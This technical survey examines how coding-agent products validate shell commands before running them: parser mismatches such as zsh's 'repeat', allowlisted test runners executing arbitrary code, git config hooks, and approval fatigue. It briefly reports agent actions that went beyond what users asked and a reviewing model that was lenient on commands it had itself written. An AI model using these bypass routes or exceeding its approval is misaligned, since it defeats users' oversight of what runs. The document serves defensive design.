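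If tree-sitter-bash reports an error for zsh syntax, Codex doesn't split the script, and at worst the user gets a prompt. Text that both grammars accept but parse differently is more dangerous. For example, tree-sitter-bash parses `repeat 3 echo salt` without error as one command with the argv `["repeat", "3", "echo", "salt"]`, while zsh parses it as a loop around `echo salt`. Neither an allow rule nor a deny rule for `echo` matches that argv. A validator that requires a matching allow rule therefore still prompts the user, but one that permits anything not explicitly denied would let the command run.

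Codex avoids much of the risk by accepting only a short list of node types. Most zsh-only syntax needs a dollar sign, brackets or a filename pattern, and Codex refuses to split scripts that contain expansions or unquoted patterns. The remaining risk comes from plain words that have a special meaning in zsh. Products that accept more of the grammar face more risk. Tyriar acknowledged this gap in VS Code, and Claude Code's early text checks close it for only two zsh expansions.

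OpenAI's engineers have already dealt with the same kind of fault in Codex's handling of PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. Codex's hand-written PowerShell parser didn't recognise one bracketed construct and treated it as an ordinary argument, so Codex could classify a line as safe without checking the command inside the brackets. In December 2025, the engineers replaced the parser with a script that gets the syntax tree from PowerShell itself, because they had found no PowerShell grammar comparable in quality to tree-sitter-bash.

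The same solution would be harder for zsh, which can check a script's syntax without running it but reports only errors and doesn't output a tree. A simpler remedy is to run the approved text in the shell whose grammar the validator used. If the validator parses bash, the product can start bash even when the user's own shell is zsh. Agents rarely need zsh features, and models write bash fluently. But programs and settings from the user's zsh startup files may be missing, so some commands that work in the user's terminal would fail in the agent's shell. On macOS, the bash that Apple supplies is also much older than the version Parable matches.

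Zsh can also start in a mode that imitates the standard Unix shell. This mode restores word splitting and turns off the usual form of glob qualifiers and the expansion of `=npm`, but some zsh-only syntax still works.

### A grammar for zsh

Zsh has a tree-sitter grammar, georgeharker's *tree-sitter-zsh*, which is an extensive rework of the bash grammar. The official tree-sitter project of the same name is archived and dormant. Version 0.25.0 of georgeharker's grammar is available as a Python package for Linux, macOS and Windows, so a product that already uses tree-sitter could add it without changing its parsing library.

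The documentation lists one known gap, in the delimiters for the options `s::`, `n::` and `b::`. Zsh allows other paired characters in place of the colons, but the grammar accepts only colons. For example, zsh splits a value at commas for both `${(s:,:)ITEM}` and `${(s/,/)ITEM}`, but the grammar supports only the first form. A validator is safe if the grammar reports an error for the second. If the grammar instead returns a clean tree with the wrong structure, the validator can't detect the mistake, so developers should test such forms before relying on the grammar.

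The zsh grammar may have more gaps than the one documented. People still find serious faults in tree-sitter-bash after years of bug reports from its use in editors and coding agents. The zsh grammar started from the same code and covers a larger language, so it may have inherited some of those faults. No test suite like Parable's compares its output with zsh's own parse trees. Until one does, a validator could use the grammar to find commands for deny rules, where extra matches are harmless, and restrict automatic approval to plain words that mean the same in both shells.

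### CARE's test with four shells

Liu and colleagues appear to measure zsh coverage. They rewrapped their 65 dangerous bash commands for zsh, dash (a small shell that follows the POSIX standard closely) and BusyBox (a single program that contains a shell and many standard tools), then ran all four versions through CARE and its bashlex parser.

| Result | Bash | Zsh | Dash | BusyBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
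| Commands that failed to parse | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dangerous commands detected | 89% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Verdicts that differed from the bash version | – | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The zsh test measures whether CARE can remove the outer call to zsh, which is why bashlex, a translation of bash's parser, appears to handle zsh better than bash. According to Liu and colleagues, CARE removes that call before it parses, so for a harmless command such as `zsh -c "ls recipes"`, bashlex would receive only `ls recipes`, which is bash text. The test commands contained no syntax specific to zsh, and CARE did not check its parse against zsh's. The researchers define CARE's scope as bash and sh.

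Even so, the zeros are hard to explain. If CARE removes the wrapper and restores the original text, the roughly seven commands that failed as bash should fail again. Liu and colleagues say most of the seven changed verdicts came from a set of similar commands whose arguments the "dialect parsers" grouped differently, but they describe only one parser, bashlex.

CARE may sometimes leave the wrapper in place. Bashlex would then parse only a program name, an option and one quoted string, which it can do whatever the string contains. In one of the paper's worked examples, CARE does keep a `bash -c` call, counts the call itself as a sign of risk and gives the command a score of 0.18, enough for a warning. If the same happened with the zsh and dash versions, that would explain both the absence of parse errors and the perfect detection rate. This guess conflicts with the researchers' statement that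 CARE removes these wrappers.

A proper test of zsh coverage would need commands that people have written for zsh, including some with glob qualifiers and parameter expansion flags. For each command, it would compare the programs and arguments the validator lists with the programs zsh starts and the arguments it passes them. It would count rejected commands separately from misread ones.

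## What does a correct tree leave undecided?

A correct tree shows each program's name and the words the program will receive, except those that depend on expansions. It doesn't show what the program will do with them. For example, `tar -tf recipes.tar` lists the files in an archive, while `tar -xf recipes.tar` unpacks them and overwrites any existing files with the same names. In the tree, each is a `command` node with two arguments, and the two differ by one letter inside a `word`.

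The shell's grammar can't supply the missing meaning, because each program interprets its own arguments. *An Order-Aware Dataflow Model for Parallel Unix Pipelines* (2020) points out that the number of Unix commands is unlimited and that each may do anything. Li writes the effects of a command as Eff(*s*, σ), where *s* is the text and σ is the state of the machine when the command runs, including the environment and the files inside and outside the project. A validator that reads only *s* gives the same text the same verdict even if σ has changed. Knowing more about `tar` is enough to distinguish the two commands above, but in other cases the effects depend on files or earlier commands, and the text alone doesn't determine them.

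### Options that write files or start programs

Many programs that people use only for reading have an option that saves the result to a file, and some have an option that starts another program. Some text tools accept a short script as an argument, and the script can write files or start programs. A word's position can also matter. In `cp notes.txt backup.txt`, the tree labels both filenames `argument`, but `cp` reads the first and overwrites the second. A few inspection tools write their output to a second file if the command names one.

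Codex approved 39 of 55 such commands, which was typical of the products Li tested. Continue allowed 9, Mistral Vibe 20, and the other six between 39 and 47. In these cases the validator and bash agreed on the list of commands, so a better parser wouldn't have helped. An early version of Li's own checker, ShellPlan, that lacked specifications for individual programs still allowed 32.

To deal with this problem, Mistral Vibe has 15 hand-written guards for particular programs and a check for paths outside the project. Even so, seven of the 20 commands it allowed started another program.

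### Specifying what each program may accept

As with node types, developers can list either the options they forbid or the options they permit. A list of forbidden options is usually shorter at first, because most options are harmless. But the developers have to find every harmful option, in every spelling the program accepts, and search again whenever a new version of the program is released. Lists of forbidden programs have the same weakness. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 real lists and found that, depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it failed to block another command that could perform it.

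A list of permitted forms makes omissions safe. For `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, it might look like this:

```
program:    head
options:    -n   followed by a whole number
            -c   followed by a whole number
            -q   with no value
operands:   any number of files inside the project
otherwise:  ASK
```

This specification covers `head -n 5 notes.txt`. The `-v` in `head -v notes.txt` only adds the filename as a heading, but the command would cause a needless prompt until someone added `-v` to the specification. A specification for a program that writes to its second filename would permit only one operand.

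The validator has to separate options from arguments the same way the program does. As with wrappers, it needs a list of which options take a value, and it must also recognize that `-qn5` combines two options in one word. These rules vary between systems. On macOS, `stat -f` takes a format as the next word, but in GNU's version `-f` takes no value. A specification is therefore valid only for a particular implementation.

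safe-chains, an approval checker for coding agents, works from permitted forms. It approves only the combinations of commands and options in its lists and leaves everything else to the user. Its automated tests give every listed command an unknown option and fail if the checker accepts it. Developers can also add examples that the checker must approve or reject. These tests catch errors in applying the lists, but they can't reveal that a permitted option does more than the developers thought. The documentation also warns that read-only commands can still disclose sensitive files, which the agent would then send to the model's provider.

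Writing specifications takes a lot of work. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, describe a system that produces them automatically:

1. A language model reads a program's manual and lists its options, the type of value each one takes, and the number and order of its operands.
2. Caruca generates many valid combinations of options and arguments, together with files and directories for the program to act on.
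3. It runs each combination in a sandbox and records which files the program reads, creates, changes or deletes.
4. It converts the records into a specification.

Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands that researchers had already specified by hand. The model also correctly described 99.7% of the options and arguments of 120 commands. By default, Caruca tries at most four options at a time. That covers ordinary use well, because 99.6% of about 665,000 commands in scripts on GitHub had no more than two options.

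Caruca's specifications are meant for speeding up scripts and finding bugs in them, but a validator could also use the recorded file effects to decide which options to permit. An attacker can choose a rare combination of options that Caruca never ran, so the validator should escalate any untested combination. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which can change a program's behaviour as much as an option can.

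Extracting option names from documentation takes less work but is less accurate. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests a checker that compares the options in a command with those in the program's manual and help text. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the full checker, which also tested syntax and whether the program existed, caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the option check, so the extracted lists must have been missing real options. If such a list were used to decide which options to permit, the gaps would only cause extra prompts. But the method establishes only that an option exists, and someone still has to decide whether it is harmless.

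### CARE, which scores danger

A validator can also score how dangerous a command looks, as CARE does. Liu and colleagues set the values of its four signals as follows:

| Evidence | Scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The program's purpose | From 0 for read-only programs and 0.15 for local writes to 1.00 for destructive programs, with additions for certain options and targets | 30% |
| Paths | 0.10 for reading most system files, 0.70 for writing to them, and at least 0.85 for any access to files that hold secrets | 30% |
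| Known patterns | Up to 1.00, from 139 rules that come mostly from public catalogues of attack techniques | 30% |
| Structure of the tree | From 0.05 for an ordinary pipe to 1.00 for a pipe into an interpreter | 10% |

Bashlex supplies the program names, arguments and redirections that the other layers use. Additional code examines the options of some programs, including `find`, `tar` and `docker`, because what these programs do depends on their options. When a command's score falls in the warning range, CARE denies the command immediately if it meets certain conditions, such as writing to a protected path. If it meets none of them, a language model reviews the command and the evidence and decides whether to allow it.

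The main test used 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones. CARE detected 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and blocked three harmless ones (0.91%). F1, a measure that combines missed commands and false alarms, was 85.64%:

F1 = 2 × detected / (2 × detected + false alarms + missed) = 334 / (334 + 3 + 53) = 0.8564

A language model that classified every command without CARE's evidence detected 67.27% of the harmful commands and blocked 11.25% of the harmless ones. CARE's own model reviewed only 23 of 117 warnings and allowed three, all harmless file transfers between computers. Without this model, CARE blocked six harmless commands and had an F1 of 84.99%.

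CARE's model made the guard less effective on 600 commands that the same model had written in response to prompts describing attacks. With no guard, 449 of them ran successfully in a sandbox. CARE reduced this to 224 without its model, but only to 315 with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too lenient because it had written the commands.

CARE's low rate of false alarms depends partly on how it treats programs whose purpose it doesn't know. With no other evidence, an unknown program scores 0.105 and one that fetches data from a network scores 0.12, both below the limit of 0.15. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.10, the version without a model detected 213 of the 220 dangerous commands but blocked 76 of the 329 harmless ones. Doubling the weight of the program's purpose, which also puts both kinds of program over the limit, gave exactly the same rates. So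 the extra detections and false alarms probably came from unknown programs and those that fetch data from a network.

### What CARE's ablation measures

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation on the version that has no language model: they removed one part at a time and measured how much performance dropped. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Evidence removed | Dangerous commands detected, of 220 | Harmless commands blocked, of 329 | F1 | Change in F1, in points |
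|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 6 | 84.99% | – |
| Tree and its structure | 161 | 6 | 83.20% | −1.79 |
| Known patterns | 134 | 1 | 75.49% | −9.50 |
| Paths | 116 | 5 | 68.04% | −16.95 |
| Program's purpose | 93 | 6 | 58.31% | −26.68 |

The scoring formula limits how much structure can contribute, so the table alone doesn't establish that a validator barely needs a parser. Structure has a weight of 10%, so even the most suspicious structure adds only 0.10 to the score, which is below the threshold for a warning. Apart from the rule for failed parses, structure can change a verdict only when other evidence has brought the score close to a threshold.

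The test also can't have removed everything the tree provides. The layers for purpose and paths need program names and filenames, which normally come from bashlex. Without these names, detection would have fallen at least as far as it did when the researchers removed the program's purpose alone. The layers must have got them another way, perhaps from a simpler splitter, although Liu and colleagues don't describe one. The 1.79 points therefore measure the loss of the structural score and perhaps of some accuracy in splitting commands.

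An allowlist also depends on parsing more than a danger score does. Consider the earlier example, with a policy that allows `grep` but requires a prompt for `mkdir`:

`grep -n "salt && pepper" recipes.txt && mkdir reports`

CARE allows the line even if it misses `mkdir` and detects only a read-only program, but the error doesn't change its verdict, because finding `mkdir` would add only 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 for the local write. In an allowlist, missing `mkdir` changes the verdict from ask to allow. A danger score can also work with badly split text, since a suspicious word counts wherever it appears, but an allowlist has to account for every command.

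A direct test would use the same allowlist with several parsers and count the commands wrongly allowed with each. Li's comparison of products comes closer to this than the ablation does, although the products differed in their rules as well as their parsers.

The loss of 26.68 points supports the view that names and structure aren't enough, but its size partly reflects the formula. Because the researchers fixed the weights and limits in advance, removing a layer with a 30% weight lowers many scores without lowering the limits. A system tuned to work without that layer might lose less. CARE's coverage of programs also has gaps. Its F1 was 68.91%, which corresponds to about 41 detections, on 69 dangerous commands whose programs were not in the catalogue entries used to write its rules.

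### Tools that run the project's code

A specification can describe every option of a test runner without describing what the tests do. The effects of `npm test` or `pytest` depend mostly on the project's code, and a coding agent's job is to change that code. Formal's *allowlisting some bash commands is often the same as allowlisting all* makes this argument about Claude Code and Go. If a user lets the agent edit files and run `go test` without approval, the agent can write any program into a test file and run it. The same applies to `go generate`, which runs commands written in the source code and is often part of a build.

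Formal considers what the rules make possible, however unlikely the model is to do it. That is the right standard for an allow rule, because the user won't see the later commands. Users can still approve tests, which agents need to run constantly, but they should grant a rule for `go test` knowing that it approves all the code the tests can reach, including code the agent has just written.

Li had ShellPlan judge commands from real agent sessions under a read-only policy that also allowed `pytest` and `diff`. It admitted 398 commands, of which 44 had effects that the policy prohibited, all from `pytest`. The 348 commands that used only programs with specifications had no prohibited effects, apart from git updating its own index. The agents were trying to fix bugs, not carry out attacks, and many of the effects may have been as harmless as saving a cache file. Still, the results show that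 a validator can learn little from the text of a test command about which files will change.

Running the tests in a sandbox is more practical than having the validator track the agent's file edits and ask the user to approve the tests again after each one. Agents usually run tests because they have just edited something, so the validator would prompt the user almost every time.

### Configuration files

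Some programs read a configuration file before they act, and the file can change what an approved command does. For example, a line in `pytest.ini` can add options to every run of `pytest`, even when the argv contains only the program's name. A validator that compares the argv with a list of permitted options doesn't check the added options.

Git is a harder case because agents use it often and its settings can name other programs to run, such as hooks, file filters and tools for displaying differences. Even a read-only git command may start one of these programs. A validator can inspect the repository's settings before each git command and escalate if any aren't on a list of harmless ones, as ShellPlan does. It also has to check for repositories nested inside the project, since each has its own settings.

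The same mistake can occur in the product's own code. Li found that Codex ran a git command at startup, outside its sandbox, and that this command started a program named in an untrusted repository's settings. A validator of the model's commands could not have stopped it, because Codex ran the command before the model had proposed anything.

### State carried from one command to the next

Each command can change σ for the next one. Suppose the agent writes a script, `count.sh`, that contains `wc -l notes.txt`, and the user permanently approves `bash count.sh`. If the agent later replaces the script's contents with `mkdir reports`, the approved text stays the same but has a different effect. Changes to variables, the working directory and git's settings can also carry over to later commands.

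A product can reduce this problem by starting every command in a new shell with a fixed directory and environment. This stops variables from carrying over between commands, but files still persist. CARE judges each command in isolation, and Liu and colleagues exclude dangers that develop over a session, such as downloading a file in one step and running it in another. Each step still has to pass the check, but may look acceptable on its own.

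Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studies how much a validator can learn by considering more than a command's text. One component converts the command into a structured action, and a separate gate, which never parses shell text, applies the policy to that action. The action records the operation, its arguments, the files that any paths lead to after following links, and the zone that contains each file, such as a writable work area or a protected directory. If the command gives the program's path, the action also includes a digest that identifies the contents of the program's file. The first component splits commands at semicolons and line breaks, and the gate judges each part separately. If the text contains pipelines, subshells or command substitutions, the first component marks the action as undecidable.

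The gate gave the expected verdict on all 61 cases in a fixed table, in two rounds. Jing also ran 65 scripts with and without the gate. Twenty-five had effects that the policy prohibited when run without it, but none did with it, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. A profile for AppArmor, a Linux security system that restricts programs, stopped only 17 of the 25 under the same policy. One reason is that a profile that lets a program write to a directory can't stop it from destroying what is already there, so a sandbox doesn't make the gate redundant.

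The tests are small, and Jing wrote both the rules and the cases. To look for gaps in the tests, Jing deliberately introduced 50 faults into the gate, and the tests detected 46. Three of the other four revealed situations that the tests didn't cover.

Jing's account of what the gate cannot know is more useful than the perfect scores:

- **Earlier statements.** If one statement changes `PATH`, the gate doesn't take the change into account when it judges a program name in the next.
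- **Names without paths.** The gate can't determine which file a bare name such as `npm` refers to, because that depends on the system.
- **Program identity.** A digest can reveal that a program is a renamed copy of another, but only if someone maintains a list of known programs.
- **Effects outside the file system.** A network request may not involve any path, so the gate has no target to judge.

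The first two limits can combine. After a change to `PATH`, the gate has neither the new value nor the location of the file that `npm` now refers to.

A validator can allow an unsafe action when information about it is missing. The gate originally sent every action without a target to the user. Jing relaxed this rule for programs that only print text, and one deletion then changed from "ask" to "allow" because the first component had failed to extract its target. The gate could not distinguish an action with no target from one whose target had been missed. Jing restored the prompt for any action whose arguments contain signs of a path.

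## How often do these validators stop harmless commands?

How often a validator stops harmless commands depends more on the product than on its parser. In Li's November 2026 comparison, five products that use tree-sitter-bash escalated between 2% and 23% of a set of read-only commands. In recordings of real agent sessions, two of these products escalated about 40%.

### Two errors to weigh against each other

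A validator can err by escalating a harmless command or by allowing an unwanted one (an over-allow). It could eliminate the first error by allowing every command, or the second by escalating every command, so an escalation rate means little unless it is reported with the over-allows under the same policy.

Users who get too many needless prompts stop reading them or turn them off, and the validator then protects very little. This problem is easy to overlook because each prompt takes only a few seconds to answer, while one harmful command allowed by mistake could destroy a project.

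### Five products with the same grammar

Li gave each product the same read-only policy in that product's rule format. The policy allowed 18 inspection programs such as `ls`, `grep` and `wc`, six read-only git commands, and restricted uses of `find` and `sed`. Li then ran each product's unmodified checker on 161 read-only commands and 316 others. The counts in the second column are calculated from Li's percentages.

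| Product | Read-only commands escalated, of 161 | Escalation rate | Other commands allowed, of 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 3 | 1.86% | 53 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 2.48% | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 3.73% | 39 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 17.39% | 2 |
| Codex | 37 | 22.98% | 2 |

Codex escalated twelve times as many harmless commands as Qwen Code, although both use tree-sitter-bash. The gap must come mainly from what each product does with the tree. Codex stops analyzing a script if it contains a variable or a redirection, and Mistral Vibe adds its own guards and path checks. The three looser products don't check output redirections, according to Li, which probably explains why they allow some commands they should escalate. They differ by only one to three escalations, too few to rank them.

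Other products don't fit the simple trade-off between the two errors that the table suggests. Roo Code, which uses shell-quote and builds no tree, had the same escalation rate as OpenCode and only 12 over-allows. Continue did worse than Roo Code on both measures, with an 11.18% escalation rate and 18 over-allows. Good rules can therefore make up for a weak parser on ordinary commands, but they don't when an attacker chooses the syntax, as Roo Code's poor results on Li's syntax combinations showed.

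Li's choice of commands makes the strict products look better. Li started with 184 read-only candidates and removed 20 script fragments that used undefined variables and three commands with macOS-only options. On the full set, the rate of stopping harmless commands rises to 30.98% for Codex and 26.09% for Mistral Vibe, while the rates for the other three products barely change.

The comparison has other limits. One researcher, who also developed a competing checker, did the work, and it covers only specific versions of each product. Translating one policy into several rule formats can't make the rules exactly equivalent. With only 161 commands, changing one verdict moves a rate by 0.6 percentage points.

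An escalation in this test doesn't always mean a prompt in practice, either, because Codex can run a command inside its sandbox when no rule matches it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval.

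### What happened in recorded sessions

Li also replayed 60 recorded agent sessions and traced what each command did. The sessions contained 564 read-only steps. Subtracting the over-allows from the commands each checker admitted gives these results for the three tree-sitter-bash products that Li tested this way:

| Product | Read-only steps escalated, of 564 | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 96 | 17% |
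| Gemini CLI | 223 | 40% |
| Codex | 231 | 41% |

In the first test, Codex's rate was six times Gemini CLI's, but here the two rates are almost equal, probably because the agents kept using commands the policy didn't list, especially `cd`. A strict walk and a loose one both escalate any command that no rule covers. OpenCode prompted less, but 74 of the 542 commands it allowed had effects that the policy prohibited. Of those, 59 were here-documents that wrote files.

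### Habits that cause refusals

Agents often join several commands on one line, and every command needs a matching rule. Even a harmless `| head -n 5`, added to shorten the output, needs a rule for `head`. Suppose a user's rules cover 95% of the simple commands an agent runs and matches are independent. A line with *k* commands then runs without a prompt with probability 0.95ᵏ, which is 86% for three commands and 77% for five.

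Across the whole set, Li's own checker escalated 221 read-only commands. `cd` caused 130 of these escalations, and `nl`, which numbers lines and was missing from the policy, caused another 68. All 345 commands in the sessions from the agent OpenHands began with `cd` and the project's path.

Users of the code editor Cursor have also reported its agent running `cd` before other commands. In the forum thread *`cd` and allowlist*, rahilsondhi complained that the agent might change directory before a `docker compose` command, and a reply advised against putting `cd` on the allowlist. In another thread, *Cursor not honoring command allowlist*, a user who suspected that unlisted commands were running removed `cd` from the list. The agent ran `cd` before everything, so the user then had to approve every command. Cursor's staff replied that they had fixed the fault long before and couldn't reproduce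 it.

A validator that allows `cd` must track the current directory, as it does when it checks redirections. A product can make most of these `cd` commands unnecessary by starting each command in the project directory and telling the model that it does.

**Here-documents.** Agents often write a commit message as a here-document inside a substitution:

```
git commit -m "$(cat << 'EOF'
Add Ana's recipes
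EOF
)"
```

runok used to reject some commands of this form with the error "unclosed quote", according to runok's *Next (unreleased)*. Behind its tree walk, it had a second splitter that worked character by character. The splitter treated the message as shell code, so a quotation mark in the prose, like the apostrophe in `Ana's`, looked like the start of a string. runok's developers fixed this by taking all quoting from the tree. In Codex, the change by viyatb-oai that added support for here-documents also made approvals treat `/bin/bash` and `bash` as the same shell, so users no longer had to approve equivalent calls twice.

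Comments and quotation marks can make Claude Code ask for permission to run harmless commands. runok's documentation shows it asking about `git log --oneline -5` because the model had put a comment on the line above, and about `git log --oneline -5 && echo "---" && git status`, with a warning about quoted characters in flag names. AndersHeie reported in *Add option to disable 'Command contains quoted characters in flag names' warning* that an update had made the same warning appear for `git commit -m "message"`, even when an allow rule matched. A syntax tree separates the parts of all these commands correctly, which suggests that the prompts came from checks on the raw text.

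A Cursor user on Windows had allowed `git status` but got a prompt when the agent added `2>$null`, which discards error messages. The prompt had an option to "always run" `git`. As *Command Allowlist* describes, accepting it approved every git command, not just `git status`, but Cursor prompted again for the same line because no allowlist entry could approve a redirection.

A strict walk, such as Codex's, stops at loops and substitutions by design, but agents can often do without them. A loop that runs `wc -l` on three known files can become `wc -l salt.txt pepper.txt thyme.txt`, which contains only plain words. For a substitution, the agent can run the inner command first, as in the earlier line-counting example.

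### What users do when prompts pile up

Some users respond by writing broader rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the model run any Python program it writes.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 61% of the plans Claude presented. About 62% of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Broad rules for interpreters such as `python` and `node` were common. Most prompts therefore changed nothing, though this doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

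To test whether people pay attention to approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. If the less careful testers also got through more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer.

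Independent surveys point the same way, though they rely on what developers say about themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put questions about permissions to 107 practitioners, who could choose several answers:

| Response to permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
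| Approve by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee said that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, so they would approve most prompts for read-only commands anyway. By contrast, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Even careful developers seem to often approve agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after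 Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative approval prompts in 31. Approval prompts usually show the command but not which files it will change.

### When a stricter validator stops helping

Escalating an unwanted command helps only if the user then refuses it. Let *a* be the share of unwanted commands that the validator allows, and *h* the share of the remaining ones that the user approves. The share that runs is:

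*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

In Li's test, *a* was 0.6% for Codex and 16.8% for Qwen Code. Combining these values with data from different users gives only a rough illustration, because many of Li's 316 commands were ordinary file changes, while Anthropic's testers saw something plainly dangerous.

| User | Unwanted commands that run with Codex's rate | With Qwen Code's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 10% of them | 11% | 25% |
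| Approves 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did | 86% | 89% |

The stricter validator cuts the number of harmful commands that run by more than half if the user is attentive. It makes little difference for a user like the testers, and could even do harm if the extra prompts wear the user down. If the approval rate is 83% early in a session and 95% after many prompts, 86% of harmful commands run with the loose validator and a fresh user, compared with 95% with the strict validator and a tired user.

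Reducing needless escalations therefore improves security as well as convenience, as long as the validator doesn't let more harmful commands through. One way to do this is to let more commands run in a sandbox without asking the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, and warns that the protection depends on configuring the sandbox correctly.

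Another option is to send escalations to a language model first. Claude Code has done this by default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans since August 2026, and in that mode it ignores very broad allow rules so that they can't bypass the review. In the tests in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user asked for. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the later experiment with paid testers. Willison, a software developer and blogger, stressed these misses while agreeing that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour.

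## Can the approved tree be executed instead of the original text?

The approved tree can be executed instead of the original text for a limited set of commands. ShellPlan, which Li presented in November 2026, turns a command into a tree, checks the tree and then starts the programs itself, so no shell reads the text again. It works well for searching and inspecting files, but it covers only part of bash and can't limit what a test runner does once the runner has started.

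### One text, two readings

All eight products that Li examined approve one reading of a command and then pass the original text to a shell, which reads it again. Codex does this even when it has split a script into commands and has a complete argv for each one. The approval therefore depends on the soundness condition, *G*(*s*) = *B*(*s*).

If the product executes its own list, *G*(*s*), bash's list no longer matters. In the earlier example, where the validator finds `echo hello` but misses `mkdir reports`, only `echo` would start. The result may not be what the agent intended, but no program runs without a check.

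### From text to plan

ShellPlan reads the command once and produces either a reason to escalate or a plan. A plan has this grammar:

```
plan     =  command
         or plan ;  plan
         or plan && plan
         or plan || plan
         or plan |  plan

command  =  assignments, words, redirections
```

The first word of each command must be a literal program name. The other words can contain plain text, variables, filename patterns and command substitutions. Each command substitution holds a smaller plan. The grammar has no loops, conditions or function definitions. ShellPlan also lacks some common shorthand, such as `~` for the home directory and lists in braces, and escalates commands that use it.

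This harmless command fits the grammar:

`grep -n "$ITEM" *.txt | head -n 5`

The plan has two commands with a pipe between them. Before starting either one, ShellPlan checks every command in the plan, including any inside substitutions:

1. The policy must permit the program, which can't be an interpreter or another program that runs code from its arguments.
2. If the program has a specification, the arguments must fit it, as far as the text determines them.
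3. Any assignment in front of the program must set a permitted variable, which means one for language, time zone or display. `NODE_ENV=test npm test` therefore escalates.
4. Every redirection must lead to a permitted file.
5. While git runs in a pipeline, no other command in that pipeline may write a file through a redirection or be a program without a specification.

ShellPlan looks inside `env`, `timeout` and `command` to find the program they would start.

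### A second check after expansion

ShellPlan expands the words itself, so it can check the result instead of guessing at unknown words. If `ITEM` is `salt` and the folder contains two text files, `grep` would receive this argv:

`["grep", "-n", "salt", "notes.txt", "recipes.txt"]`

Just before starting `grep`, ShellPlan compares the expanded argv with the specification and the deny rules. This catches options that the original text didn't contain. For example, if the value of `ITEM` begins with a hyphen, `grep` treats it as an option, and ShellPlan checks whether the specification permits that option. ShellPlan also finds the program's file and refuses to run it if it is inside the project, because a stranger's repository could supply its own `grep`.

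ShellPlan then calls `execve`, the operating system's function for starting a program with a given argv. It handles `echo` and `pwd` without starting a program. Substitutions are less of a problem than in other designs, because ShellPlan has already approved the nested command before it needs the output.

The second check can stop a line halfway. In `npm test && grep -n "$ITEM" *.txt`, the tests have already run when ShellPlan examines the final arguments of `grep`. ShellPlan also stops if an unquoted variable's value contains pattern characters such as `*`, which bash would match against filenames.

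### Specifications for 20 programs

The specifications cover inspection tools such as `ls`, `grep` and `sort`, along with `sed`, `find` and six read-only git subcommands. Each specification has the same form as the earlier example for `head`.

`sed` is harder because its argument is a small script. ShellPlan uses GNU `sed`'s restricted mode, which rejects scripts that write files or run programs. It first tests the script in that mode on empty input, then keeps the restriction on for the real run. `sed` therefore both checks and executes the script, which avoids relying on a separate parser that might interpret it differently.

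Before each git command, ShellPlan uses fixed read-only queries to compare the settings of the repository and its submodules with a list of harmless settings. The rule about pipelines prevents a neighbouring command from changing a setting after this check.

Li tested whether the specifications match the real programs. ShellPlan matched the programs on whether an option takes the next word as its value for all 1,213 options tested. An earlier round had found nine mismatches. Li also tried 85 permitted git settings with nine subcommands each, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. These tests used particular versions, such as git 2.43.0 and GNU `grep` 3.11.

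### Checking files as they open

ShellPlan opens redirection targets itself, so it can check each path at that moment and catch a link that has changed since the approval.

Under a read-only policy, output can go only to `/dev/null`. If the policy permits writing in the project, ShellPlan first rejects targets outside the project, targets in git's own directories, and existing files with more than one hard link. (A hard link is an additional name for the same file, and that name could be outside the project.) When the time comes to write, it takes these steps:

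1. It confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.
2. It walks down from the project's root one directory at a time and refuses to follow symbolic links.
3. It opens the target without emptying it.
4. It confirms that the target is an ordinary file with only one name, and only then empties it.

Li ran a 1,000-round test in which another process kept swapping a directory for a link that led out of the project. No write landed outside the project, but 741 rounds ended in errors that ShellPlan's code didn't handle.

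### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a mathematical model of ShellPlan.

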